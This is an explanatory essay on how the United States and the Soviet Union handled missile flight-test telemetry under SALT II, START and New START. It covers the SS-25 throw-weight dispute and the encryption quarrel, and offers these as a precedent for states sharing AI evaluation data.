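# Missile test telemetry exchange as a precedent for sharing AI performance data between states

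## Missile telemetry, AI tests and three treaties

Missile telemetry is the measurements a missile takes of its own performance during a test flight, most of which it radios to the ground. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each listened in on the other's tests. In 1991 they signed START, a treaty that cut their long-range nuclear forces and required each government to give the other recordings of the telemetry from nearly every flight test, along with the information needed to interpret them. A much smaller exchange followed under a successor treaty, New START, which expired in February 2026.

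Companies and government institutes now test AI systems, and a state might want to show a rival some of the results or ask to see the rival's. Can states learn how to do this from the way two nuclear rivals exchanged missile data? The answer depends on what the missile data contained, what each treaty required, and what an AI test produces.

### What a missile measures, and why it broadcasts

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts for most of its path. The treaties covered telemetry from intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*, the glossary annexed to START, defines an ICBM as having a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. Negotiators of the US-Soviet *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT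 II, chose that figure because it is the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union.

Both kinds climb in stages, each a motor with its own fuel that drops away when it burns out. One or more reentry vehicles sit at the top and carry the warheads back down through the atmosphere. Missiles with several reentry vehicles often also have a small maneuvering platform that aims at one target after another and releases a reentry vehicle toward each. A flight test is a launch made to measure or confirm how the missile performs, and the reentry vehicles on it carry no live warheads.

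Little of a missile is left to examine after a test flight, so engineers fit it with sensors and a transmitter. Receivers on land or at sea collect the broadcast, and analysts use it to assess how the missile performed. If the missile blows up mid-flight, the builder still has the data it sent before the explosion. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), by the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists acceleration, temperatures and the times at which stages separate among the routine measurements. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), by the Congressional Research Service, adds how long the fuel burned and how many times the missile maneuvered to release a reentry vehicle.

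The broadcast is a stream of bits with a fixed layout. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the US commentary on START's telemetry rules, explains that bits make up words, words make up frames, and a recognizable pattern of bits marks where each frame begins or ends. One position in the frame might hold an acceleration and the next a temperature. Two measurements can also alternate in the same position. The builder's engineers know the layout because they designed it, but anyone else receives numbers with no labels to show what they measure.

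Radio also fails during reentry, when friction with the atmosphere surrounds the vehicle with a layer of charged particles that blocks telemetry signals. Some missiles therefore record measurements on board for engineers to recover later. For this reason, START's definition of telemetry included measurements recorded for later recovery as well as those the missile broadcast. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy group, quotes the definition in a commentary on the New START talks.

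### The listeners

Anyone with a good antenna in the right place can pick up the measurements a missile radios to its builder. Many Soviet test ranges lay deep inside the country, out of reach of existing American intelligence systems, but ICBMs fired in tests came down on the Kamchatka peninsula, in the far east, where the United States could get closer. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA), describes HARDBALL, a collection system that went into service in the late 1960s on Shemya, an island in Alaska, to collect data from missiles coming down on Kamchatka. Ships, Navy aircraft, satellites and transportable ground stations filled gaps in coverage. Ships and planes often had to be in position before a launch, so in 1964 the Defense Department set up a center to warn the operators of all its sensors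 that a test was coming.

Analysts then had to interpret the signal, and Bernard lists the steps. They had to establish that it carried telemetry, link it to a particular test, and form some idea of the test's purpose. Most signals had many channels, and the analysts had to work out which channel carried which measurement and how the Soviet engineers had coded it. They wanted to know how much weight the missile could lift, how far it could go and how accurate it was. No single type of sensor could answer these questions, so they combined telemetry with radar, infrared and optical data.

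Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well they did. Bernard wrote this account largely for museum guides, and The Space Review reports that his fuller history, from 2004, was declassified with substantial portions still redacted.

Arms control treaties call this equipment "national technical means of verification". The term covers a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations, which it can use to check a treaty without the other side's help. The Congressional Research Service notes that both countries would run these systems even without a treaty, because they supply basic intelligence. The phrase appeared in the first strategic arms agreements of 1972, and Bernard suspects that the negotiators left it vague on purpose.

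### The three treaties

Telemetry matters to a treaty that limits what missiles can do as well as how many a country may have, because some of a missile's characteristics only become apparent in flight. According to a history of SALT II hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), this is why monitoring test programs was an important part of verifying that agreement. One such characteristic was throw-weight, roughly the load a missile can deliver.

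| Treaty | Signed | In force | Duty on telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | No exchange; neither side may deliberately deny telemetry when that impedes verification |
| START | July 1991 | 1994 to December 2009 | Broadcast telemetry openly, with limited exceptions, and hand over recordings from every flight test with the data needed to read them |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 to February 2026 | Exchange recordings from an equal number of launches, at most five a year |

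President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never approved it. Each government still said it would comply as long as the other did. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking that commitment, and in May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its forces on the SALT limits.

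Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START in Moscow on July 31, 1991, along with the *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, which contains the detailed rules on recordings. The treaty did not enter into force until 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It expired on December 5, 2009. The United States and Russia signed New START four months later, but it took effect only on February 5, 2011, so for fourteen months no treaty obliged either country to hand over telemetry. The same has been true since February 2026. In April, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the last nuclear arms control treaty between the two largest nuclear powers had lapsed with nothing to replace it.

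SALT II did not require either side to share telemetry. It only partly limited denial, meaning deliberate steps to stop the other side from reading the signals. Each side could transmit as it liked, even in code, unless the coding impeded verification. The two governments did exchange data under the treaty, but only on the number of weapons in each category it limited.

Some recent writing is imprecise about this history. The Diplomat's *Telemetry Exchange Could Anchor China-US Strategic Stability Dialogues*, an opinion piece favoring a US-Chinese exchange, traces the practice to the SALT talks and says START codified it further. Mayhew and colleagues write that SALT II entered into force in 1979, though the same passage notes that it was never ratified. These slips place the precedent more than a decade too early. Washington and Moscow agreed to hand over recordings in 1991, as the Cold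 War was ending and twelve years after they first agreed to any limit on telemetry denial.

### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a test of how well an AI system performs a defined set of tasks. The system is built around a model, a program that developers have trained on very large amounts of data. Training adjusts billions of numbers that determine the model's behavior. Nobody can tell what the model can do by reading those numbers, so people find out by giving it tasks.

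The tasks might be repairing faults in software, answering chemistry questions, or breaking into a practice computer network. Each task needs a rule for what counts as success. A software repair could count if the program passes a set of automatic checks, but a human or another model might have to grade an essay.

A model on its own takes text or images and produces an output, usually text. To repair software, it has to open files, run the program, read the error and try again. The harness is the software that lets it do this, and it sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. They may reword the instructions, allow more computing time, or train the model further on similar tasks. A team that stops early will usually report a lower result for the same model than a team that keeps going.

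Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any task in a set on a single try. If the harness allows one attempt per task, the model's expected score is 30%. If it allows five and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the same model's expected score rises to about 83%. This assumes that the attempts are independent. They often aren't, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain would usually be smaller.

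Most people see only the final score of an evaluation, often a single percentage. The test record behind it contains the tasks, the harness settings, transcripts of what the model wrote and did at each step, and the scoring of every answer. This record normally stays on the computers of whoever ran the test. Unlike a missile test, an AI test doesn't broadcast data that a rival could pick up.

### Verification and confidence-building

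States can want each other's test data for two purposes. One is verification, which means checking whether a party keeps a binding obligation. The Congressional Research Service describes a sequence in which a government starts with the treaty's language to determine what to look for, monitors the other side, analyzes what it has collected, decides whether the other side has complied, and chooses a response if it has not. The decision on compliance is essentially political, because the information nearly always leaves some doubt and the treaty text may also be unclear.

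In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence that the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration set a stricter standard, called effective verification, which also required the ability to detect lesser violations that might call for a political response. The Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice, particularly when officials were defending a treaty before the Senate.

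The other purpose is confidence-building, which means making a rival's conduct more predictable without limiting its forces. At the Stockholm conference of 1986, for example, European and North American states agreed to give one another extensive data on their military exercises and to invite observers to some of them. This could reassure observers that an exercise was only an exercise, without requiring any state to reduce its army.

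Verification can itself build confidence, and many analysts cited this as the main reason to continue START's monitoring after the treaty expired. But the two purposes require different data. To verify a limit, a government needs the measurements relevant to that limit from every missile the limit covers. A sample can be enough if the government only wants reassurance.

Telemetry has served both verification and openness. Under START, each side used it to help check limits on throw-weight and on the number of warheads a missile could carry. Verifying the obligations in New START did not require telemetry, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, but the two governments agreed to exchange some for the sake of openness.

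## How flight data showed what a missile could carry

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, and most of SALT II's limits were on launchers. The treaty allowed each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers at first and 2,250 from 1981, with lower ceilings for launchers of missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads. A silo counted as one launcher whatever missile it held. The Soviet SS-18 carried ten warheads, but START II, a later treaty that never took effect, would have let Russia put single-warhead missiles in 90 of the SS-18's silos, according to FAS's *RT-2PM*, a reference page on the smaller Soviet SS-25 missile. Russia would have had to pour five meters of concrete into the bottom of each of those silos so that it could not hold an SS-18 again.

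A state with fewer launchers can still have missiles that carry more in total. In the declarations for January 2009, which the US government published as *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009), Russia had 814 deployed launchers and bombers and the United States had 1,198. But the Russian missiles had a combined throw-weight of about 2,302 metric tons, compared with 1,717 for the American ones.

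In the 1970s the Soviet lead in throw-weight worried many Americans, because a missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads. Edward Rowny, an American negotiator who broke with SALT II, put that lead at 3.5 to 1. He pointed out that even the smallest of the newer Soviet missiles, the SS-17, had four warheads, while the SS-19 had six. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes a common assumption of the time that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 percent of America's ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400, which at ten warheads each would deliver 2,100. The article adds that American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy's value, so the fear may well have been overdone. But the fear was about how much each missile could carry, which the United States could not learn by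 counting silos.

### The performance limits in SALT II

SALT II defined throw-weight as the combined weight of a missile's reentry vehicles, the device that aims or releases them, and its penetration aids, which are decoys and similar equipment for getting past defenses. Negotiators had to decide which parts of a missile counted as its load. For example, a device for aiming a single reentry vehicle counted toward throw-weight only if it could add no more than 1,000 meters per second to the vehicle's speed, because a more powerful device was in effect another rocket stage.

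SALT II barred each side from building an ICBM with a greater throw-weight than the heaviest one already deployed. It also let each side flight-test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) recounts that the Carter administration first proposed to ban all new types and Moscow refused. Allowing one each left room for the American MX and one new Soviet missile. Ralph Earle, who helped negotiate the treaty, later called the restriction only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

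Both sides could keep modernizing their existing missiles, so they needed a test for when a modernized missile counted as new. They compared each missile with the types that had flown by May 1, 1979. It counted as new if it had a different number of stages, if any stage had switched between liquid and solid propellant, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent. Missiles that became lighter only because they carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys were an exception.

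The baseline for the one permitted new type came from its own flight tests. Engineers could adjust the design until the twenty-fifth launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. Over the last twelve launches of that period, no dimension or weight could differ by more than 10 percent between any two launches. After that, each had to stay within 5 percent of its value at the final launch of the period.

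SALT II also tied each existing type of ICBM to the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test by May 1979. The limit for SLBMs was looser: any of them could carry up to fourteen, the most that either side had flown on one. The treaty lists the tested numbers for both kinds of missile:

| Missile | Country | Most reentry vehicles in a flight test |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (ICBM) | United States | 7 |
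| Poseidon C-3 (SLBM) | United States | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (SLBM) | United States | 7 |
| RS-16, or SS-17 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 4 |
| RS-18, or SS-19 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 6 |
| RS-20, or SS-18 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 10 |
| RSM-50, or SS-N-18 (SLBM) | Soviet Union | 7 |

The limit for each type of ICBM was the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in flight tests, so nobody had to look inside a nose cone to set it. A type that had flown with ten was limited to ten. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven but deployed it with no more than three, and separately promised to stay at three.

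The SALT II negotiators anticipated some of the ways a builder might try to get around the limit. A builder could rehearse extra releases without dropping anything, so the treaty counted maneuvers for aiming and releasing a reentry vehicle, whether or not one was released. A builder could also make the warheads smaller to fit more of them, so the treaty barred reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest already flown on that type of ICBM. Because a single-warhead missile might have a great deal of unused capacity, the treaty required the reentry vehicle to make up at least half of the throw-weight on existing types that had a device for aiming it.

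### From acceleration to weight

The Soviet Union did not disclose the specifications of its missiles, as the Washington Post noted, so American analysts had to calculate them from test flights. The calculation of throw-weight starts from the fact that a given push accelerates a light object more than a heavy one. A rocket stage gets lighter as it burns propellant, so its acceleration rises if the engine keeps pushing equally hard.

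Here is an invented example. The final stage of a missile has constant thrust and burns 3,000 kg of propellant. Sensors on board measure the acceleration that the thrust produces, leaving out gravity, and it rises from 20 m/s² at ignition to 60 m/s² at burnout. The same push now produces three times the acceleration, so the mass must have fallen to a third of what it was. The lost two-thirds is the 3,000 kg of propellant, which means that 1,500 kg remains. With a₀ for the first acceleration and a₁ for the last:

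burnout mass = propellant × a₀ / (a₁ − a₀) = 3,000 × 20 / 40 = 1,500 kg

That figure still includes the empty stage, with its casing and nozzle. If the empty stage weighs 400 kg, the throw-weight is 1,100 kg, which the analyst can calculate without knowing the thrust.

If the stage really held 3,300 kg of propellant, the burnout mass would be 1,650 kg and the throw-weight 1,250 kg, about 14 percent higher. The acceleration would be identical, because a heavier stage with a proportionally stronger engine speeds up in the same way. Acceleration gives only the ratio between the mass at ignition and the mass at burnout, so better sensors wouldn't help, and the analyst needs at least one actual weight from another source.

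A 10 percent error in the estimate of the propellant produces a 14 percent error in the estimate of the load, nearly three times the margin in SALT II's rule on new types. To estimate this missile's throw-weight to within 5 percent, the analyst would have to know the propellant to within 110 kg, or less than 4 percent, and the weight of the empty stage exactly. An outsider might estimate the propellant from the size of the stage and the kind of fuel it burns. Real stages are also harder to analyze than this one because their thrust can vary during the burn.

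The number of reentry vehicles is easier to establish. The platform has to maneuver before each release, and the maneuvers show up in its acceleration. A count is also a whole number, so a small measurement error is unlikely to turn six releases into seven. START later required each side to provide an acceleration profile, a table of a missile's acceleration through its flight. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* mentions using this profile to count reentry vehicles and to help analyze throw-weight. Acceleration can do little more than help with the throw-weight analysis.

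### The SS-25 dispute

The 5 percent rule soon led to a dispute. In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile that it declared to be its one new type. Four months later it flew the SS-25, a small solid-fuel missile with a single warhead. The Soviet Union called this a permitted modernization of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s, but the United States called it a prohibited second new type. Timbie (1985) noted in *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, a memo to the deputy secretary of state, that the American objection rested on the difference in throw-weight between the SS-25 and the SS-13.

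The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. That is ten times the permitted margin. FAS reports a larger American claim, that the SS-25 had twice the throw-weight. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a presidential directive, called the evidence convincing and said it came from nearly three years of Soviet testing. Gertz (1986), a press account of a US compliance report, reported more than 20 flight tests.

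The Soviet government denied, through its news agency Tass, that there was a second new type. *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Tass as saying that the Americans were presenting an old missile, "modernized in strict accordance with the SALT II treaty," as a new one. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, was more specific in June 1986, saying that the United States had underestimated the throw-weight of the SS-13 and overestimated that of the SS-25. The Washington Post reported that he cited technicalities, which the United States rejected.

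Akhromeyev's reply was possible in principle, because both American figures were estimates, but the errors would have had to be large. If the true difference was 5 percent and the Americans had made equally large errors about the two missiles, the SS-13 could lift about 20 percent more than they thought, and the SS-25 about 16 percent less. In the invented example, a modest mistake about propellant produced an error nearly that big. For Akhromeyev to be right, the Americans must have made two such errors in opposite directions and failed to correct them despite observing more than 20 flights of the newer missile. The Soviet government could have released its own figures to support him. Instead, according to US officials, it encrypted the SS-25's telemetry more heavily than that of any other missile, which the United States charged as a separate violation.

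The White House also argued that Moscow was in violation even if the SS-25 was an old type, because its reentry vehicle would then have to make up at least half of its throw-weight, and it did not. This charge depended on the same disputed throw-weight estimate as the first. If the Americans had overestimated the SS-25's throw-weight, as Akhromeyev said, then the reentry vehicle made up a larger share of it than they believed.

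The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) said that the administration's accusations were much weaker than they appeared. But it also said that the Soviet Union was trying to exploit loopholes and ambiguities in the treaty, and cited the SS-25 as one example.

Moscow eventually supplied figures for both missiles. Before signing START in 1991, the two governments exchanged extensive data about their forces in a Memorandum of Understanding. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that most entries did not count as agreed, so that either side could challenge them later. The initial throw-weights of existing missiles were an exception, agreed to the nearest 50 kg. The memorandum lists 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, which is 67 percent more. Even with the largest possible rounding error, the difference would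 be about 56 percent.

So the American estimate was, if anything, a little low. START defined throw-weight slightly differently from SALT II, so the later figures cannot strictly prove a breach of the earlier treaty. But it's hard to see how a change of definition could have turned a 5 percent gap into a 67 percent one. Moscow agreed to these numbers too late for them to affect the dispute. By then, the United States had stopped observing SALT II's limits five years earlier, and the Soviet Union had deployed 288 SS-25s.

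Throw-weight remained a difficult subject in the START talks. In his *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny recalls that the Soviets refused to let it help define a new type, although he considered it the best measure of what a weapon could do. START did limit growth, and under the State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, neither side could increase the throw-weight of an existing type by more than 21 percent. An error like the one in the invented example would fit within that margin, though it was enough to make a compliant missile look like a violation under the 5 percent rule.

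### Capabilities that nobody has tested

SALT II's limit on reentry vehicles was based on the reasonable assumption that a government would hesitate to rely on a missile to do something it had never done. To attack ten targets, the maneuvering platform has to release ten reentry vehicles one at a time, without disturbing their paths and with limited fuel. A fault in the eighth release might not appear in any ground test. Military planners also need to know how many warheads are likely to arrive, and without flight tests they would have only their engineers' calculations. Flight tests could remove these doubts, but they are expensive and the other side can watch them, whereas a developer can test an AI model repeatedly in private.

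A limit based on past tests, however, does not remove the knowledge gained from them. The United States had already flown the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles when it promised to deploy only three, so it could in principle have used that knowledge to return to seven. The Soviet SS-N-18 had also flown with seven, and START counted it as carrying three. In both cases the lower number depended on a promise about deployment, because the testing was already done.

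It is also unclear how many flights a government needs before it will trust a weapon. The first SS-25 regiment went on duty in July 1985, but according to FAS, test firings continued until December 1987. Russia first deployed the SS-25's successor, the Topol-M, in late 1997 after only a few flights. A government under pressure may settle for a few successes. FAS reports that the Soviet Union flew the SS-25, its single-warhead missile, at least once with four warheads, and may have flown it with two in 1991. It never developed a multiple-warhead version, but the flights led American negotiators to press for rules that would make it harder to add warheads suddenly.

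The two sides also need different degrees of confidence that a missile will work. If it has an even chance of releasing its extra warheads correctly, its owner might think it too unreliable to plan around, but a country it could be used against would have to take it seriously.

The assumption is weakest for throw-weight. Releasing more warheads requires a sequence of maneuvers that may go wrong in new ways, but lifting more weight mostly requires a powerful enough missile, and engineers can calculate what it will lift. A government could fly a new missile with a light load, have a low throw-weight counted against it, and add weight later. To prevent this, START counted at least the greatest load that a new missile could, by calculation, deliver to 11,000 kilometers for an ICBM or 9,500 kilometers for an SLBM. For existing types, it counted the greatest throw-weight demonstrated in flight.

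They had to fix a distance because a missile can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance. They also fixed the calculation's other assumptions, including full propellant tanks and a spherical, non-rotating Earth. Podvig (2022), in *Exploring Options for Missile Verification*, sees promise in this general approach. Summarizing a chapter by Markus Schiller, he writes that no single formula captures a missile's range, but that states could agree on a set of parameters and check them with reasonable access to the missile and its flight tests.

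Under START, the country building the missile still did the calculation, and it could use its own methods as long as it kept to those assumptions. If the other side disputed the result, the builder's figure stood until the treaty's joint commission resolved the matter.

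## SALT II's ban on encryption that impeded verification

American estimates of throw-weight depended on reading Soviet telemetry. A test missile usually sent its data over 40 to 60 channels, according to the Washington Post, and from the mid-1970s Soviet engineers encrypted some of them. Only someone with the key could turn those signals back into measurements.

The United States wanted SALT II to restrict telemetry encryption, but its negotiators could hardly discuss it without hinting at what American antennas could pick up. For several years the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations forbade them to mention it, even while pressing for a general ban on "deliberate concealment measures". A Soviet negotiator eventually raised the subject.

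### What Article XV allowed

Article XV of the SALT II treaty allowed each party to check compliance using satellites, listening stations and other national technical means, within international law. Neither party could interfere with the other's means of verification. The article also banned deliberate, but not accidental, concealment that impeded this verification.

In a common understanding attached to SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each side could transmit telemetry by any method, including in encrypted form. But neither side could deliberately deny telemetry to the other, for example by encrypting it, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty."

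A government accusing its rival of a breach therefore had to argue that the rival had deliberately withheld data and that this made a treaty limit harder to verify. Encrypting data on missile accuracy was easy to defend because SALT II did not limit accuracy. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), an article in Aviation Week, reported that Soviet negotiators cited accuracy as something they should be free to encrypt.

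Other channels were harder to classify. An American official told Robinson that without data on fuel flow, analysts would struggle to work out a missile's range, launch-weight and throw-weight. In the last section's invented example, the analyst needed to know how much propellant the stage held. A channel showing that the stage burned 50 kg a second for a minute would have given the answer, 3,000 kg. The treaty did not limit fuel flow, but an analyst might need that number to check the limit on throw-weight. A solid-fuel missile has no fuel flow to measure, so the channels needed for verification could differ between missiles.

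The treaty did not list the measurements that had to stay readable or set a threshold for "impedes", although the negotiators had put numbers on other loose terms. For instance, they defined a "significant increase" in test launchers as one of 15 percent or more.

Nobody had the authority to settle a disagreement about the word, either. Questions about compliance went to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where American and Soviet delegations met regularly and could discuss ambiguous situations and volunteer information to reassure each other. But the treaty gave the commission no power to rule on a dispute, and because the two governments were its only members, it could not reach a conclusion that the accused government rejected. American negotiators conceded at the time that deciding when encryption was extensive enough to break the rule was a "judgment call", and according to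 the Washington Post, Reagan administration officials later conceded the same.

### The talks of 1978

In July 1978 the Soviet Union tested an SS-18, its largest missile, and sent much of the telemetry in code. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* described the code as complex and called the encryption perhaps the most difficult issue still facing Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister.

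Vance went to Moscow in October with a fairly modest proposal that the two sides write down which test data they could and could not scramble. The Soviet government refused, according to Beecher (1978), in *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating*, a Boston Globe article based on accounts from unnamed officials. CIA director Stansfield Turner then called for a ban on all telemetry encryption. He told the White House that without one, he would feel bound to warn the Senate during the ratification hearings how hard the treaty would be to verify.

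This was a serious threat, because the treaty needed the Senate's approval. But other agencies doubted that a firm stand on encryption was worth much. Some officials accused Turner of exaggerating the importance of the data and setting back the chances of a treaty, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979).

Turner's proposal had the advantage that anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was complying, because a listener can usually recognize an encrypted channel without knowing what it carries. Under a partial rule, the listener also has to know whether the hidden data matters for verification. One of Robinson's officials made the same point, saying the Soviet Union was using a one-time code, which is all but impossible to break. He asked how the United States could be certain that none of the encrypted data was related to verification.

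It is unclear whether the United States ever formally proposed Turner's total ban. Rowny, one of the American negotiators, recalled in *Engineer Memoirs* that the American position was "No encryption, period." The Washington Post reported that the United States did not propose one, mainly because its negotiators argued that Moscow would never accept it. By late December, Vance was working from the partial rule.

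Vance met Gromyko in Geneva in late December 1978. *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) reports that on December 21 Gromyko said the two sides could agree on a principle banning the denial of telemetry when that denial impedes verification. The next day Gromyko confirmed that the Soviet wording created an obligation and added that the SCC could consider disputes about it. But he had not yet acknowledged that withholding telemetry could ever impede verification, and Soviet officials had previously claimed that telemetry was irrelevant to it. If the Soviets held to that claim, they could accept the rule and still encrypt all their telemetry.

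On December 23, in a meeting held mostly without interpreters, Vance tried to close the gap with an example. He told Gromyko that the Soviet practice of July 29 would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" him, Vance wrote in his *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), and said he would recommend the text to the Politburo. The atmosphere was worse than the day before, and the two men made little progress on other issues. Carter wrote on his copy of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

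Vance had evidently hoped to establish a precedent, but he had only Gromyko's silence, which he reported in a secret American message. State Department historians found no other record of the meeting. The United States had no signed document to produce if a Soviet official later denied that the two sides had agreed on anything about the July test.

On December 21, the day Gromyko endorsed the principle, the Soviet Union flew another SS-18 with encrypted telemetry. The Carter administration told Moscow that the new rule would prohibit this kind of encryption. Officials told the New York Times that the administration had received no reply by the end of January.

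Citing an example appealed to the Americans because they could call the encryption on a whole flight unacceptable without revealing which channels they needed. But an example only settles cases that closely resemble it. A Soviet engineer who encrypted half as many channels on the next flight, or different ones, would not know whether he had broken the rule.

Rowny called the compromise a "Catch 22" and "a meaningless exercise". He said the Soviet Union agreed not to encrypt data relevant to the treaty's provisions but then refused to put what the Americans wanted into those provisions, so the treaty would have no provisions to which the rule could apply.

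He was right that each limit Moscow kept out of the treaty also reduced the telemetry it had to leave readable, most clearly in the case of accuracy. But the treaty did limit launch-weight, throw-weight and the number of reentry vehicles, and flight data was relevant to all three. The rule therefore applied to some telemetry, though the two governments had not agreed which.

### The quarrel from 1979 to 1986

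Early in 1979 the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran, which a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, quoted in Aviation Week, described as a round-the-clock watch on Soviet missile tests. Whether encryption impedes verification depends on what else the other side can observe, so the same Soviet encryption might have impeded verification in 1979 but not in 1978. The treaty did not specify whether a country had to encrypt less because its rival had lost a monitoring station.

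American officials also worried about a "tape bucket", their name for a capsule that would record telemetry, drop from the missile and parachute down, leaving much less to intercept. They told Robinson that the draft treaty did not specifically rule it out. The final text prohibited deliberate denial of telemetry "such as" by encryption, so Washington could have argued that the ban covered the capsule. Moscow could have replied that the treaty regulated how it transmitted telemetry but did not require it to transmit any.

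The disputes resumed within months of the signing. By early 1980 the Soviet Union had tested a new submarine missile that sent important data in code. The treaty was still before the Senate, but Washington had told Moscow it expected both sides to observe the rule on concealment in the meantime, according to officials quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Secret test irks America*. The Washington Post reported that Soviet encryption rose sharply around 1981.

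President Reagan's administration formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984 and again in February 1985. The White House found that Soviet encryption had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment since 1982. It distinguished the two because the treaty was never ratified. A country that has signed a treaty is supposed not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, and the administration treated this as a legal duty. Once ratification was no longer being considered, only the two governments' promises to comply remained. These periods leave out 1981, around when encryption rose most.

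Soviet officials maintained, in public and through diplomats, that their encryption was within SALT II's limits. When an American delegate asked in the SCC why the Soviet Union had concealed data from a test of the SS-25, the Soviet commissioner denied the charge, but added that the two sides "have no strict obligations to act in accordance" with a treaty that was never ratified. The exchange comes from a secret 1984 American report, which Gertz (1985) described in the Washington Times article *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*.

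The American case was also open to challenge. According to the secret report, the United States had no normally available substitute for the encrypted data on the SS-25 and two other new missiles. Yet the White House also said it had convincing evidence that the SS-25 was an illegal new type. A Soviet lawyer might have argued that, if the evidence was convincing, the encryption had not impeded verification.

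The two American claims can both be true, because encryption can make small violations undetectable while large ones remain obvious. By the figures Moscow later agreed to, the SS-25 was so far over the 5 percent margin that analysts could detect the difference even with poor data. They would have had far more trouble with a missile whose throw-weight had grown by only 8 percent.

Even with readable telemetry, the 5 percent margin may have been too fine for American analysts to measure. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an article by a critic of SALT verification, said that they had needed more than two years to determine the characteristics of the SS-19, at a time when the Soviet Union was not yet encrypting on a large scale. The article also cited reports that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by about 10 percent. Moscow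 could have argued that encryption therefore made no difference, since the Americans could not measure a 5 percent change anyway, while Washington could have argued that it needed every channel because it had so little precision to spare.

After Reagan gave up the SALT II limits in May 1986, the SCC held a special session in July at Soviet request, but it changed nothing. On November 28 the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by deploying its 131st heavy bomber equipped to carry cruise missiles. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, issued early in 1987, Reagan gave a pattern of Soviet violations as his main reason for abandoning the limits. Encryption was one part of that pattern, along with the SS-25 missile and a radar that the United States considered illegal under a different treaty. By then the White House was describing Soviet encryption of missile telemetry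 as "almost total".

If that description was accurate, the Soviet claim to be complying with the rule was very weak. People can disagree about whether encrypting ten of fifty channels impedes verification, but it is much harder to argue that encrypting nearly all of them does not, unless telemetry is irrelevant to verification, as Soviet officials had claimed in 1978.

### The problem of naming the data

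In the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), the Soviet Union asked the United States which telemetry channels it needed. The request seemed reasonable, since Soviet engineers could then leave those channels readable and encrypt the rest, but the United States refused to answer. CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a secret interagency paper for the commission's autumn session, confirms both the request and the refusal.

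By answering, the United States would have revealed a good deal about its intelligence. If Washington asked for fuel flow but not acceleration, Soviet engineers could infer that it was already getting acceleration some other way, perhaps from radar, and look for a way to block that source too. According to Gertz, the secret 1984 report stated that the United States refused because an answer would have shown the Soviet Union the limits of American collection systems.

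Officials believed the Soviet Union had already acted on such knowledge. One weapons expert told Robinson that Moscow had been working on the tape capsule since it discovered how much the United States relied on intercepting telemetry.

A list of the telemetry channels needed for verification would also have given the Soviet Union permission to encrypt the rest, and the United States would have had little basis to object. That mattered because the United States also used telemetry for purposes other than checking the treaty. Data on accuracy, for example, helped it judge how dangerous a missile was.

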